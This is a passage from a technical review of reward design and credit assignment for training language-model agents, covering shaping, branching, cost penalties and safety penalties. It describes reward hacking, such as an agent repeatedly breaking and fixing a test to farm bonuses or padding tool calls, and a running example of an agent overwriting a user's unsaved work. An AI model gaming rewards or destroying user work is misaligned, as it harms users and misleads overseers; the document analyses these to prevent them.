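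Ng and colleagues also prove the converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, may make a suboptimal policy look best. A flat bonus of 0.1 would have been harmless in the example only because the gap between the two choices is 0.2.

Flat bonuses are especially risky when the agent can earn them repeatedly. In one early experiment, a simulated cyclist received a bonus for moving towards its goal and learned to ride in a loop that kept earning the bonus. Similarly, a coding agent that receives a bonus each time a failing test passes could repeatedly break and fix the same test. If the potential is the number of passing tests, the agent loses as much reward for breaking a test as it gains for fixing it.

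This kind of bonus doesn't help GRPO. All runs in a group start from the same task, so with $\gamma = 1$ each return changes by the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, and subtracting the group average removes it. Methods that credit turns separately can benefit from it. If the potential is the critic's prediction $V$, the reward plus the bonus equals $\delta_t$, so critic-based credit can be seen as a special case of shaping.

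The theorem requires the potential to return to 0 when the run ends, including when the harness cuts it off. If an unfinished run keeps 0.3 for reproducing the bug, the developer is rewarding partial work, which may be sensible but changes the task.

### Comparing runs in the same state

A developer can also estimate credit without a critic by comparing what different runs did in the same situation. Zhang describes GiGPO, which compares whole runs, as GRPO does, and then compares turns that started from the same environment state.

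Suppose runs A, B and C all reach a point where parser.py is open with the user's unsaved edits in it. A and B ask the user to save first, and C overwrites the file. With the corrected score, their returns are 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.67. Subtracting that average gives asking a credit of +0.33 and overwriting a credit of −0.67. If all three runs had used the same command in a shared state one turn earlier, that command's credits of +0.33, +0.33 and −0.67 would cancel out.

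The hard part is deciding which states are the same. Full histories rarely repeat across long runs, so the developer has to match states on less information. If the developer matches only on the open file, the group may include a run in which the agent had already broken another file. The current turn in that run then gets less credit because of the earlier damage.

The results also depend on the reward. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Chen and colleagues found that agents trained with GiGPO solved 63.8% of tasks and those trained with GRPO solved 28.7% when only success earned a reward. When the agents also received rewards for moving boxes onto targets and a small penalty for each step, the figures were 47.7% for GiGPO and 60.9% for GRPO.

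### Branching from a saved state

If the developer can save the environment during a run, the agent can continue from the same point many times. The average result of these continuations estimates the value of that point. VinePPO does this for maths by restarting from a partial solution. Restarting a coding agent requires a copy of the computer's state as well as the context.

Branching takes a lot of compute. With four continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of the estimate is 0.25, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 continuations. Even four continuations from each turn of run B would require 160 extra partial runs.

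Zhang gives a precise account of what branching measures. To find the effect of an action $a$, one restores the state before it and also tries a reference action $a'$. The effect is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same restored state}\right],$$

where $R(a)$ is the return when the run continues after $a$. His first proposition states that the average difference between paired branches is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. The branches must share the policy that continues the run, the time limit, the scoring and the treatment of randomness.

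The credit an action gets depends on the reference action it is compared with. Suppose overwriting the user's work always scores 0, asking first succeeds 90% of the time for an average score of 0.9, and giving up scores 0. The overwrite then has an effect of −0.9 compared with asking and 0 compared with giving up. If a paper reports "the credit" for an action without naming the reference action, the meaning of that credit is unclear.

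### When the record can't reveal an action's effect

In his second proposition, Zhang constructs a case where nobody can repeat the runs, and the recorded text, actions and outcomes are not enough to tell even whether an action helps or harms.

Suppose a developer has logs of programmers repairing tests. The recorded text before a certain step is the same in every log. The programmer restarts the test server at that step in half the logs. Every repair in the logs succeeds. The programmers were watching a status light that the logs don't record, and they restarted the server when the light was on and not otherwise. The table shows two possible explanations, with the unobserved outcomes in italics.

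| What the light means | Light on: restart / no restart | Light off: restart / no restart | Average effect of restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| On: the server is stuck. Off: it works normally | 1 / *0* | *1* / 1 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 |
| On: the server is idle. Off: it holds data that a restart would destroy | 1 / *1* | *0* / 1 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |

Both explanations produce identical logs, so no method can tell them apart from such logs alone, however many it has. One would have to record the light, or restore the server and try the other action.

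The example works because the hidden light influenced the programmers' choices. In ordinary training, the agent samples each action from probabilities that depend only on its context. Among runs with the same context, its choice is therefore independent of anything outside that context, and comparing enough of these runs reveals the choice's average effect. The proposition matters most for logs of human work and for records that omit part of the model's context, such as text that a harness later deleted.

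HCAPO and C3 use a language model, rather than real branches, to estimate how a run might have gone if the agent had acted differently. Zhang treats these estimates as dependent on that model and would check them against restored branches before calling them causal.

His survey covers 69 papers up to July 2026 and sorts the obstacles to credit assignment into six diagnostics. Two researchers independently checked 42 of the papers for mechanisms that explicitly address each obstacle and agreed on 88.5% of the labels.

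| Diagnostic | Example in the test-repair task | Papers that address it, of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Transition non-closure: the same text can lead to different results | A server's cache differs between two runs with identical transcripts | 24 |
| Partial observability: the history omits something that affects the outcome | The user has unsaved edits | 10 |
| Limited replay: nobody can repeat the situation exactly | A website has changed since the run | 19 |
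| Heterogeneous actions: the units aren't comparable | A search, a file edit and a question to the user | 20 |
| Weak local verifiability: no reliable check exists for a single step | Opening a file may or may not have been useful | 32 |
| Agent coupling: one agent changes what another does | A sub-agent edits a file that another is reading | 7 |

The counts show which problems the methods are meant to address, not how common the problems are or whether the methods work. Still, only 10 of the 42 papers deal with partial observability, which made run C's mistake hard to see. Zhang adds that most methods don't separate bad decisions from missing information. If the agent had no way to learn about the user's edits, penalising the overwrite can't teach it to recognise such cases, although it may make the agent ask more often in general.

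### VETTA: credit for turns and tokens

Turn-level credit treats all the tokens in a response alike. Chen and colleagues add differences between tokens without changing the response's average credit. Their critic makes one prediction before each response and another before each token. If $A^{\text{turn}}$ is the advantage of the response and $A^{\text{tok}}_j$ that of its token $j$, the update uses

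$$A_j = A^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\left(A^{\text{tok}}_j - \text{mean}(A^{\text{tok}})\right).$$

For example, suppose a response has a turn advantage of 0.4 and three tokens with advantages of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. Their mean is 0.2, so with $\alpha = 1$ the tokens get 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.4.

Subtracting the mean raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebShop from 55.0% to 72.8%. On the text tasks, the critic keeps only the first two of the original model's 28 layers. Compared with a full critic, this cut the time spent on the critic by 87% on ALFWorld, the set of household tasks, and by 91% on WebShop.

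| Task and model size | Best other method | VETTA |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 86.1% (GiGPO) | 91.9% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 94.3% (Turn-PPO) | 95.5% |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 67.4% (GiGPO) | 73.8% |
| WebShop, 7B | 75.2% (GiGPO) | 76.0% |
| Sokoban, reward for success only, 3B | 78.1% (Turn-PPO) | 84.9% |
| Sokoban, rewards along the way, 3B | 78.7% (Turn-PPO) | 80.7% |
| ScienceWorld, 7B | 50.7% (Turn-PPO) | 52.2% |

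VETTA leads throughout, but several margins are too small to mean much. Chen and colleagues measured variation by sampling from the same trained model three times, which doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. They ran the ScienceWorld evaluation only once. The GiGPO figures for ALFWorld and WebShop come from the GiGPO paper, so the evaluations may not match exactly.

VETTA's results also depend heavily on $\alpha$, which was 1 for ALFWorld and Sokoban, 3 for WebShop and 0.25 for ScienceWorld. With the small model, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 lowered success on ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8% but raised it on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8%. At $\alpha = 1$, VETTA would have been behind GiGPO on WebShop. A developer would therefore need to tune $\alpha$ for a new task.

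With the settings in these experiments, subtracting the mean cancels out the run's actual return, so the token part contains only differences between the critic's predictions. It therefore shouldn't be read as the effect of each token.

### Credits that add up to the run's advantage

*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACTOR, which combines a critic with branching. It restores one or two saved points from each run and lets the agent continue four times from each point, for at most 15 turns. FACTOR trains a small critic on the results and uses its predictions to assign credit to each command. It fixes the first value at the run's baseline and the last at 0, so the credits always add up to the run's advantage.

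Suppose a successful run of three commands has a baseline of 0.5, and the critic predicts 0.6 after the first command and 0.9 after the second. The commands get credits of +0.1, +0.3 and +0.1, which add up to 0.5. If the critic had wrongly predicted 0.2 and 0.4, the credits would be −0.3, +0.2 and +0.6, which also add up to 0.5. The sum is therefore no evidence that the individual credits are right. In a separate check, 84.2% of the credits had the same sign as independent estimates, which used 16 continuations each.

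FACTOR then divides each command's credit among its tokens. A frozen copy of the model recalculates the probability of each token, given the command's output. If the command's credit is positive, tokens whose probability rose get a larger share. The shares within a command average 1, and long commands count no more than short ones.

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times with each method. They built FACTOR on SERL, an earlier method that also uses hindsight to weight tokens but gives every command in a run the same advantage.

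| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.4% | 64.3% | 35.5% |
| SERL | 89.8% | 80.0% | 44.7% |
| SERL, trained longer to match FACTOR's computing time | 90.4% | 80.6% | 45.3% |
| FACTOR with equal credit for all commands | 89.9% | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| FACTOR with equal shares for all tokens | 92.2% | 80.8% | 46.8% |
| FACTOR | 92.0% | 82.4% | 48.9% |

FACTOR beat SERL in all nine comparisons between matching training runs. Separate training runs are better evidence than repeated samples from one model. Giving each command its own credit accounts for more of the gain than dividing credit among tokens, which didn't help on ALFWorld. SERL had already achieved most of FACTOR's improvement over GRPO.

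The credits apply only to the text of the commands. The model's reasoning gets the whole run's advantage, so reasoning that led to a harmful command in a successful run would still have a positive advantage.

FACTOR needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL and 1.25 times as much computing time. The longer SERL training matched FACTOR's computing time but not its number of interactions, which matters more when tools are slow or cost money. FACTOR also requires an environment that the developer can restore, so it can't be used to learn from live use.

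## Charging for tokens, tool calls and time

If the score counts only the repair, runs A and B have the same return, although B cost five times as much. Better credit assignment cannot change this. A developer who cares about the difference has to add a penalty for resource use to the score.

The first decision is which resource to charge for, because the usual measures grow at different rates. Run B took 3.3 times as many turns as run A, but the amount of text processed grows faster than the number of turns. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-PO* that a tool's output stays in the context and the model processes it again on every later turn. If each turn adds one unit of text, a run of 12 turns processes 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 units and a run of 40 turns processes 820, more than ten times as many. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper, so the bill usually grows faster than the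 number of turns but more slowly than the amount of text processed.

### A flat price

The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount for each dollar, token or call. At a price of 0.2 per dollar, the reference runs score as follows:

| Run | Success | Charge | Score | Score minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 × $0.40 = 0.08 | 0.92 | +0.31 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 × $2.00 = 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.01 |
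| C | 1 | 0.2 × $0.25 = 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.34 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 × $0.10 = 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.63 |

The penalty gives A and B different scores, but it also gives B, a successful repair, a slightly negative advantage. Training would make all of B's actions a little less likely, including those that fixed the bug. Run C still scores highest, so protecting the user's work requires a separate term.

A flat price can also make giving up the best choice. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, $m$ its expected spend, $m_0$ the spend if the agent gives up at once, and $c$ the price per dollar. Attempting the task is worth $p - cm$ and giving up is worth $-cm_0$, so an attempt is better only if

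$$p > c\,(m - m_0).$$

With $c = 0.2$ and $m_0 = \$0.10$, as in run D, an attempt that costs $2.10 on average must succeed more than 40% of the time to be better than giving up. An attempt that costs $5.10 on average is no better than giving up, even if it always succeeds.

This may be what the developer wants. At a price of 0.2 per dollar, one success is worth $5, and a company that would not pay more than that for the repair should want the agent to stop. The same rule applies partway through a run, when money already spent no longer matters. If the agent has a 20% chance of finding the bug for another $0.50, it should continue, because the expected reward of 0.2 exceeds the added charge of 0.1.

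This is a problem when the developer chose the price only to reduce waste on easy tasks. Training adds another problem, because $p$ is the agent's current chance of success, which training could raise. Suppose an untrained agent solves 10% of a set of tasks at $1 per attempt but could learn to solve 80% at the same cost. At first, an attempt is worth −0.1 and giving up is worth −0.02, so training pushes the agent towards giving up. Once it stops trying, it has no successes to learn from and may never learn the 80% policy, which is worth 0.6 per attempt.

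### Prices that fall as a run gets longer

Cursor wanted Composer 2 to be quick on easy requests but to think for longer on hard ones. Its penalty rises with effort, but each additional unit costs less than the one before:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}.$$

The input $x$ is a weighted combination of six quantities: thinking tokens, tokens in tool calls, tokens in tool outputs, tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The penalty curve has slope $(1+kx)^{-q}$, where $k$ and $q$ are parameters. The penalty for the next unit of $x$ therefore starts at 1 and falls as the run continues, unless $q = 0$, in which case it stays at 1.

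Cursor's description of the penalty does not give the values of $k$, $q$ or the six weights. For illustration, $k = 1$ and $q = 2$ give

$$C(x) = \frac{x}{1+x}.$$

Going from 1 to 2 units then raises the penalty by 2/3 − 1/2 = 0.167, while going from 9 to 10 raises it by only 0.009. The penalty never reaches 1, so if the developer multiplies it by 0.2, no run can lose more than 0.2. Any task with a success rate above 20% is therefore worth attempting, however long it takes.

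Cursor reports that these penalties taught the model efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel. Parallel calls reduce the penalty because three calls in one turn add less to $x$ than the same calls in three turns.

The penalty for each further step depends on how long the run has already lasted, which is an imperfect sign of how hard the task is. An agent that repeats the same useless search for the hundredth time receives almost no extra penalty for it. Uneven effort also lowers the average penalty. If every run has $x = 5$, the average is 0.83, but if half the runs stop at $x = 0$ and half continue to $x = 10$, it is 0.45. This is desirable if the short runs are the easy tasks, but on a single task it rewards an agent for sometimes giving up immediately and sometimes searching for a long time.

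### Budgets that scale with the task

Some training tasks come with a reference solution, which gives a more direct estimate of how much work a task needs. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, use the number of tool calls in this solution, $n_{\text{ref}}$, to set a budget:

$$B = n_{\text{ref}} + \lceil \beta\, n_{\text{ref}} \rceil, \qquad \text{penalty} = \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\, n - B)}{B}.$$

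Here $n$ is the number of calls the agent made, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.5. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six. An agent that makes nine calls exceeds the budget by half and gets a penalty of 0.25, which has a weight of 0.15 in the full reward. The first six calls incur no penalty, so the agent can look around before it acts, but it also gains nothing by solving the task in three calls.

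The penalty is necessary because another part of the reward measures how many of the required steps appear among the agent's calls. Without the penalty, an agent can raise this part by calling more tools, some of which may match a required step.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the full reward and with variants of it. Besides the tool-call benchmark BFCL, they used τ²-bench, which tests conversations with simulated customers, and T-Eval, which tests separate skills such as planning.

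| Charge for extra calls | BFCL | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with 50% slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Budget without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

The budget without slack did worse than no charge on two of the three benchmarks. This fits the idea that a tight budget discourages useful exploration, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the two budgets was 6.6 points. When Abdelaziz and colleagues had a different model generate the training data, the BFCL score fell by almost as much, 6.4 points, and they describe the results of that test as within noise.

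### Where the wasted calls are

Ye and colleagues collected 221 runs by the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 to find out which tool calls an agent could do without. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools such as web search. A separate model examined every call and marked those the agent could have skipped or merged with a neighbouring call.

It found such calls in 183 of the runs (82.8%), with an average of 5.7 in each of those runs. It judged 68% of all calls removable. The larger model did only slightly better than the smaller one, with removable calls in 80.2% of its runs compared with 85.7%.

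| Form of waste | Share of the 183 runs | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that return nothing new and relevant | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Near-repeats of earlier calls | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Searches that ignore a useful clue already found | 41.5% | 73.7% |

The most common form of waste is the least associated with wrong answers. This suggests that a plain count of calls is the wrong measure, because it penalizes a repeated search as much as one that finds the answer. It doesn't prove that repeated calls cause errors, since hard questions may lead an agent to repeat itself.

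### Multiplying success by efficiency

Ye and colleagues built these findings into CARE-PO, which multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor instead of subtracting a charge. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let $\text{Cov}$ be the fraction of the required evidence that the agent found. The reward is

$$R = \left[c + (1-c)\,b\,\text{Cov}\right]\left[1 + \lambda\tanh\left(\gamma(1-u)\right)\right].$$

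The first bracket gives a success 1 and a failure partial credit of at most $b$. The second lies between $1-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$ and falls as the measured resource cost $u$ rises:

$$u = \frac{\text{calls, with exact repeats counted twice}}{\text{reference budget}} + (1 - \text{Cov}).$$

The reference budget for each task is the number of essential steps in a successful example. A judge model extracts these steps before training, a second prompt checks them, and the budget then stays fixed. If the judge sets the budget too high or too low, the strength of the pressure to make fewer calls changes, but among runs with the same answer and evidence, those with fewer charged calls still score higher.

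An additive price can rank a success below a failure. At 0.2 per dollar, a repair that cost $6 scores −0.2, which is less than run D's −0.02. In CARE-PO, a success scores at least $1-\lambda$ and a failure at most $b(1+\lambda)$, so every success ranks above every failure if

$$b < \frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The experiments use $\lambda = 0.5$, which requires $b$ to be below 1/3. The largest $b$ they use is 0.30, so failures score at most 0.45 and successes at least 0.5.

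The next table applies the four kinds of penalty to the reference runs. It assumes each turn contains one call, the reference solution needs eight calls, the successful runs found all the evidence, and run D found none. The falling-rate penalty is $0.2 \times x/(1+x)$, with $x$ in dollars. The budget column uses Abdelaziz and colleagues' settings, and the product uses $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$.

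| Run | Flat price | Falling price | Budget of 12 calls | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12 turns | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| B: 40 turns | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| C: 8 turns | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D: 3 turns | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The product removes the incentive to give up too early, because a run scores 0 if it gathers no evidence and fails, while an attempt with any chance of success has a positive expected score. For the same reason, it gives the agent no incentive to stop when a task is nearly hopeless. Only the limit on calls, 20 in these experiments, ends such a search.

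The bound also ranks individual runs, not policies, so training can still favor a policy that succeeds less often but makes fewer calls. Suppose one policy succeeds on 90% of tasks using twice the budget and scores 0.62 per success, while another succeeds on 60% using half the budget and scores 1.23 per success. Ignoring partial credit, the first averages 0.56 per task and the second 0.74.

### CARE-PO's results by model size

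Ye and colleagues trained three model sizes on 300 question-answering tasks. A tag in the prompt asks for low or high effort, and near the reference budget the penalty for a call is 2.25 times as large under the low tag as under the high tag. Users can therefore switch the same weights between two levels of effort without retraining. The table shows success rates on GAIA, with the average number of calls in parentheses.

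| Model size | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5% (8.3) | 28.1% (4.1) | 31.9% (5.0) | 31.9% (7.6) |
| 9B | 40.2% (8.3) | 40.6% (5.0) | 39.8% (3.4) | 43.8% (4.4) |
| 27B | 51.3% (10.7) | 52.1% (5.6) | 57.4% (5.2) | 54.7% (6.1) |

CARE-PO cut calls in all six cases and had a higher success rate than the untrained model in five. The comparison does not include a model trained with the same algorithm for success alone, so the higher success rates may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the penalty.

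More than half of the saving at 9B under low effort came from runs that had previously hit the limit of 20 calls. The untrained model hit the limit in 15.6% of runs and almost always answered wrongly in those runs. Training reduced the share to 1.4%. The number of calls also fell by 57.5% on the 37 questions that both versions answered correctly every time. Stating a budget in the prompt without training the model left the untrained 9B model's number of calls about the same and lowered its success rate to 35.4%.

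However, the judge model classified 21% of the removed calls as necessary. On four other question sets, training lowered the 9B model's success rate at both effort levels. On 2WikiMultihopQA, for example, it fell from 75.8% to 63.2% under low effort and to 70.4% under high effort. Most of these questions require only two facts, so few calls were unnecessary, yet under low effort the model made 23% as many calls as before. At 4B and 27B, where the reduction was smaller, success did not fall significantly.

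### The agent's own shortest success as the standard

A developer without reference solutions can compare each run with the shortest successful run in its group. This standard requires no preparation and becomes stricter as the agent improves. OTC-PO, a method from 2025, works this way. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes OTC-PO's aim as removing redundant tool calls without losing correct answers.

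This method can also become too strict. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 90% of the time when it makes four searches and 10% of the time when it guesses. In a group of eight runs, four search and four guess. The chance that at least one guess is right is $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$. In those groups the shortest success uses no calls, so the method treats four necessary searches as waste. If seven of the eight runs guess, the chance rises to 52%. The more the agent guesses, the more often the method penalizes searching, which encourages more guessing. Once all eight runs guess, the group has no searches left that could show searching is worthwhile.

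This process almost eliminated tool calls when Ye and colleagues trained the 27B model with their own implementation of OTC-PO. The number of calls fell to 0.01 per run after step 300, so they used an earlier version of the model for the comparison on GAIA. A longer training run also ended with no calls, and the success rate on the training tasks fell too. The smaller models did not collapse.

CARE-PO did not collapse at any size, but the fixed budget is only one of its three protections against collapse. The second is the coverage term in $u$. A correct guess made without any calls has $u = 1$, so it scores no better than a success that uses the whole budget. The third is a known successful run that Ye and colleagues add to every group. If all the agent's own runs fail without calling a tool, the added run raises the group's average and gives the failed runs negative advantages. The experiments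 did not test the fixed budget separately, so they don't show how much it contributed.

Other results on OTC's penalty are mixed. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports a 14.2% drop in accuracy with OTC on competition maths, although its comparison allowed OTC three calls and the other methods one. *ToolSciVer* (2026) added OTC's efficiency term to a system that checks scientific claims against figures and tables. Accuracy rose by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two benchmarks, while calls per example fell from 1.05 to 0.74. A penalty can do less harm to an agent that makes about one call per example than to one that needs five searches.

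Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, keep the moving standard but weaken the price on hard tasks. If $d$ is the share of runs in the group that failed and $\varepsilon$ is an efficiency score that falls with each call beyond the shortest success, their method, EAPO, multiplies the reward by

$$d + (1-d)\,\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, a successful run keeps 85% of its reward if three quarters of its group failed, but only 55% if one quarter failed. EAPO also bars tools in at least two of the 16 runs in each group, to show whether the agent needs them.

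With a 7-billion-parameter model, EAPO did better than ordinary GRPO on knowledge questions. The average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose from 46.8 to 51.6, and the average number of tool calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08. On maths problems, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, but the number of calls did not fall. EAPO also gives some tokens extra weight according to the model's confidence, so the penalty on tool calls may not account for all of the gain in accuracy.

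### Four ways to charge for translation

In *Translate-R1*, Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) compared several penalties for tool calls under the same conditions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks in 22 languages and let it call a much larger model as a translator up to twice per task. The smaller model hardly needs the translator for languages such as French, but depends on it for languages such as Hausa, which are rare in its training data. A good penalty should therefore suppress calls for languages like French while preserving them for languages like Hausa.

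The flat penalty subtracts 0.1 per call. OTC rewards the response in each group that uses the fewest tools. A third method shifts reward from correct answers with more calls to correct answers in the same group with fewer. Jayarao and colleagues propose a fourth method, which works like the third but applies the penalty only if at least six of the eight runs answered correctly without translation.

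| Charge for translation | Questions, rare languages | Maths, rare languages | Questions, common languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 (66%) | 62.8 (93%) | 82.3 (77%) |
| Flat price | 48.7 (1%) | 51.5 (28%) | 82.0 (0%) |
| OTC | 50.2 (2%) | 42.2 (23%) | 82.7 (0%) |
| Fewest calls among correct runs | 51.3 (2%) | 49.2 (27%) | 81.3 (0%) |
| The same, with the gate | 74.5 (48%) | 61.2 (56%) | 80.7 (20%) |

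The numbers are average rewards out of 100, with the share of permitted calls that the model used in parentheses. Under the first three penalties, the model almost stopped translating questions, even in the languages where translation raised the score by about 25 points. The gate preserved most of that benefit, but the model still translated some questions in common languages, where translation did not help.

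Suppose each run has a 30% chance of answering correctly without translation. A rule that requires only one such answer applies the charge in 94% of groups, while the gate, which requires at least six, applies it in about 1%. If the success rate is 80%, the gate applies the charge in about 80% of groups. The gate can therefore distinguish easy inputs from hard ones without information about their language.

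The model trained with the flat penalty did worse than the gated model even when the penalty is included in the score. If we subtract 0.1 for each call, it scores 0.48 on questions in rare languages, while the gated model would have scored 0.65. On maths in those languages, the scores are 0.46 and 0.50. Translation was still worth the penalty, so training must have settled on a policy that was worse than the best one available. The tendency to avoid calls in common languages probably spread to the rare ones, since the same weights handle both. Any scaling of the advantages within a group can also give a small penalty more effect than its size suggests.

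Jayarao and colleagues tried penalties from 0.05 to 0.3 without the gate, and tool use always fell to about the same level. If an agent abandons a useful tool, reducing the penalty may therefore not bring the tool back into use. The condition under which the penalty applies may matter more than its size.

### Elapsed time and parallel work

Money and calls add up across sub-agents, but time does not. Suppose the coding agent has to search four folders and each search takes 60 seconds and costs $0.20. One after another, the searches take 240 seconds and cost $0.80. If four sub-agents work at the same time and the main agent, or orchestrator, spends 20 seconds dividing the work and combining the results, the whole job takes 80 seconds. It might cost $1.00, because each sub-agent has to read the instructions. In general, for work that proceeds in stages,

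$$\text{elapsed time} = \sum_{\text{stages}} \left(t_{\text{orchestrator}} + \max_i t_i\right),$$

where $t_i$ is the time taken by sub-agent $i$. The slowest sub-agent determines how long a stage lasts, so speeding up the other three saves money at most.

A flat penalty of 0.2 per dollar favours the sequential search, which scores 0.84 against 0.80 for the parallel search. If the developer also subtracts 0.001 per second, the scores become 0.60 and 0.72, and the parallel search wins. Limits on a run have the same effect. *ParaAgent* (2026) allows 15 turns with up to three parallel calls in each, so an agent that works in parallel can make 45 calls and one that works sequentially only 15. This limit restricts elapsed time more than spending. A run that uses up its turns without answering gets −0.5 for the answer.

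A price on time does not help an agent that never tries to delegate. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, describes the reward with which the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator of its model Kimi K2.5. It has three terms:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}.$$

The first term scores the task's result. The second rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, which gives it experience of parallel work. On its own, this bonus would also reward starting sub-agents that have nothing useful to do, so the third term rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that by the end only the result is rewarded. None of the terms measures time, so any incentive to finish quickly has to come from elsewhere, such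 as a limit on elapsed steps.

The reduction to zero matters because the two bonuses are not potential-based, so they can make delegating score higher on tasks where working alone succeeds more often. Once the bonuses are small enough, working alone scores higher again. But if the orchestrator delegates in every run by then, its groups contain no examples of working alone, and it may keep delegating. A developer can guard against this by reducing the bonuses while the orchestrator still tries both approaches.

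Moonshot reports that the system can coordinate up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps. Zhang treats these figures as company claims that have not been independently verified. He surveyed 84 works and systems, with coverage ending in May 2026, and found no method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. A penalty for spending time or money affects that decision only indirectly, through the run's total score.

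## Combining safety with success and resource cost

If each dollar spent lowers a run's score by 0.2, runs A to D score 0.92, 0.60, 0.95 and −0.02, so run C ranks first even though it destroyed the user's work. To change this ranking, a developer needs a violation signal, a number that marks forbidden behaviour. In this example, the signal is 1 if a run overwrites unsaved work without asking and 0 otherwise.

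The developer also has to decide how to combine this signal with the rest of the score. They can subtract a penalty for each violation, multiply success by safety, limit how often violations happen, or rank safety ahead of everything else. The table applies all of these rules except the limit on frequency, which applies to a policy over many runs and so can't score a single run.

| Run | Score without safety | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 | Success × safety | Strict priority |
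|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixes the bug | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 | 1st |
| B: fixes it slowly | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 2nd |
| C: fixes it, destroys work | 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0 | 4th |
| D: stops and says so | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | 3rd |

### Subtracting a penalty

With a penalty of $\beta$, run C scores $0.95 - \beta$. It falls below A once $\beta$ exceeds 0.03, but below D, the harmless failure, only once $\beta$ exceeds 0.97. The penalty a developer needs therefore depends on what else the agent could do. If the agent can ask the user to save the file and then carry on, a small penalty is enough to make asking the better choice. If overwriting the file is the only way to finish the repair, the choice is between C and D, and the overwrite still scores higher with a penalty of 0.5.

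With a penalty of 0.5, group training would also discourage D's candid report about thirteen times as strongly as C's overwrite. The four scores would average 0.49, giving C an advantage of −0.04 and D an advantage of −0.51 before any division by the standard deviation.

If a monitor catches half of all violations, the expected penalty halves, so the two thresholds double to 0.06 and 1.94. Larger penalties also make each false alarm reduce the score more. If the monitor also flags 10% of harmless repairs, a penalty of 1.94 lowers A's expected score from 0.92 to 0.73.

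A developer can check whether a penalty is reasonable by converting it to dollars. At 0.2 per dollar, a penalty of 0.97 for losing the user's work is equivalent to $4.85. If the developer thinks the work was worth $50, the penalty should be 10. An attempt that would otherwise score 0.92 is then better than stopping only if the chance of destroying something is below 9.4%.

### Rubric scores in RUBAS

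Real reward designs often add up more than two or three terms. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores the tools an agent calls, the arguments it passes to them, its final response and its helpfulness. For each task, a language model writes a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, and software checks almost all of them. The main reward is a weighted average of the four scores, each between −1 and 1, with weights that depend on how the developers labelled the task.

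| Part of the score | Weight in harmful tasks | Weight in sensitive tasks | Weight in benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Arguments | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Final response | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Suppose run C fails every criterion for tool use and passes the rest, while run D fails only on helpfulness. The weights for sensitive tasks count tool use and helpfulness equally, so both runs score 0.41. Under the weights for benign tasks, C scores 0.78 and D scores −0.33. Training therefore favours C's overwrite over D's stopping only if the task is labelled benign. On an ordinary repair task, a developer would have to choose the label before anyone knew that the user had unsaved edits.

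Loye and colleagues trained three models on 2,353 synthetic tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful. For Qwen3-8B, the average risk score on four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while accuracy on the BFCL tool-call benchmark fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. With a simpler reward based on a few fixed rules, risk fell to 24.2% and accuracy to 80.8%. For Qwen3-14B, the two rewards produced much closer average risk scores, 24.8% and 26.4%.

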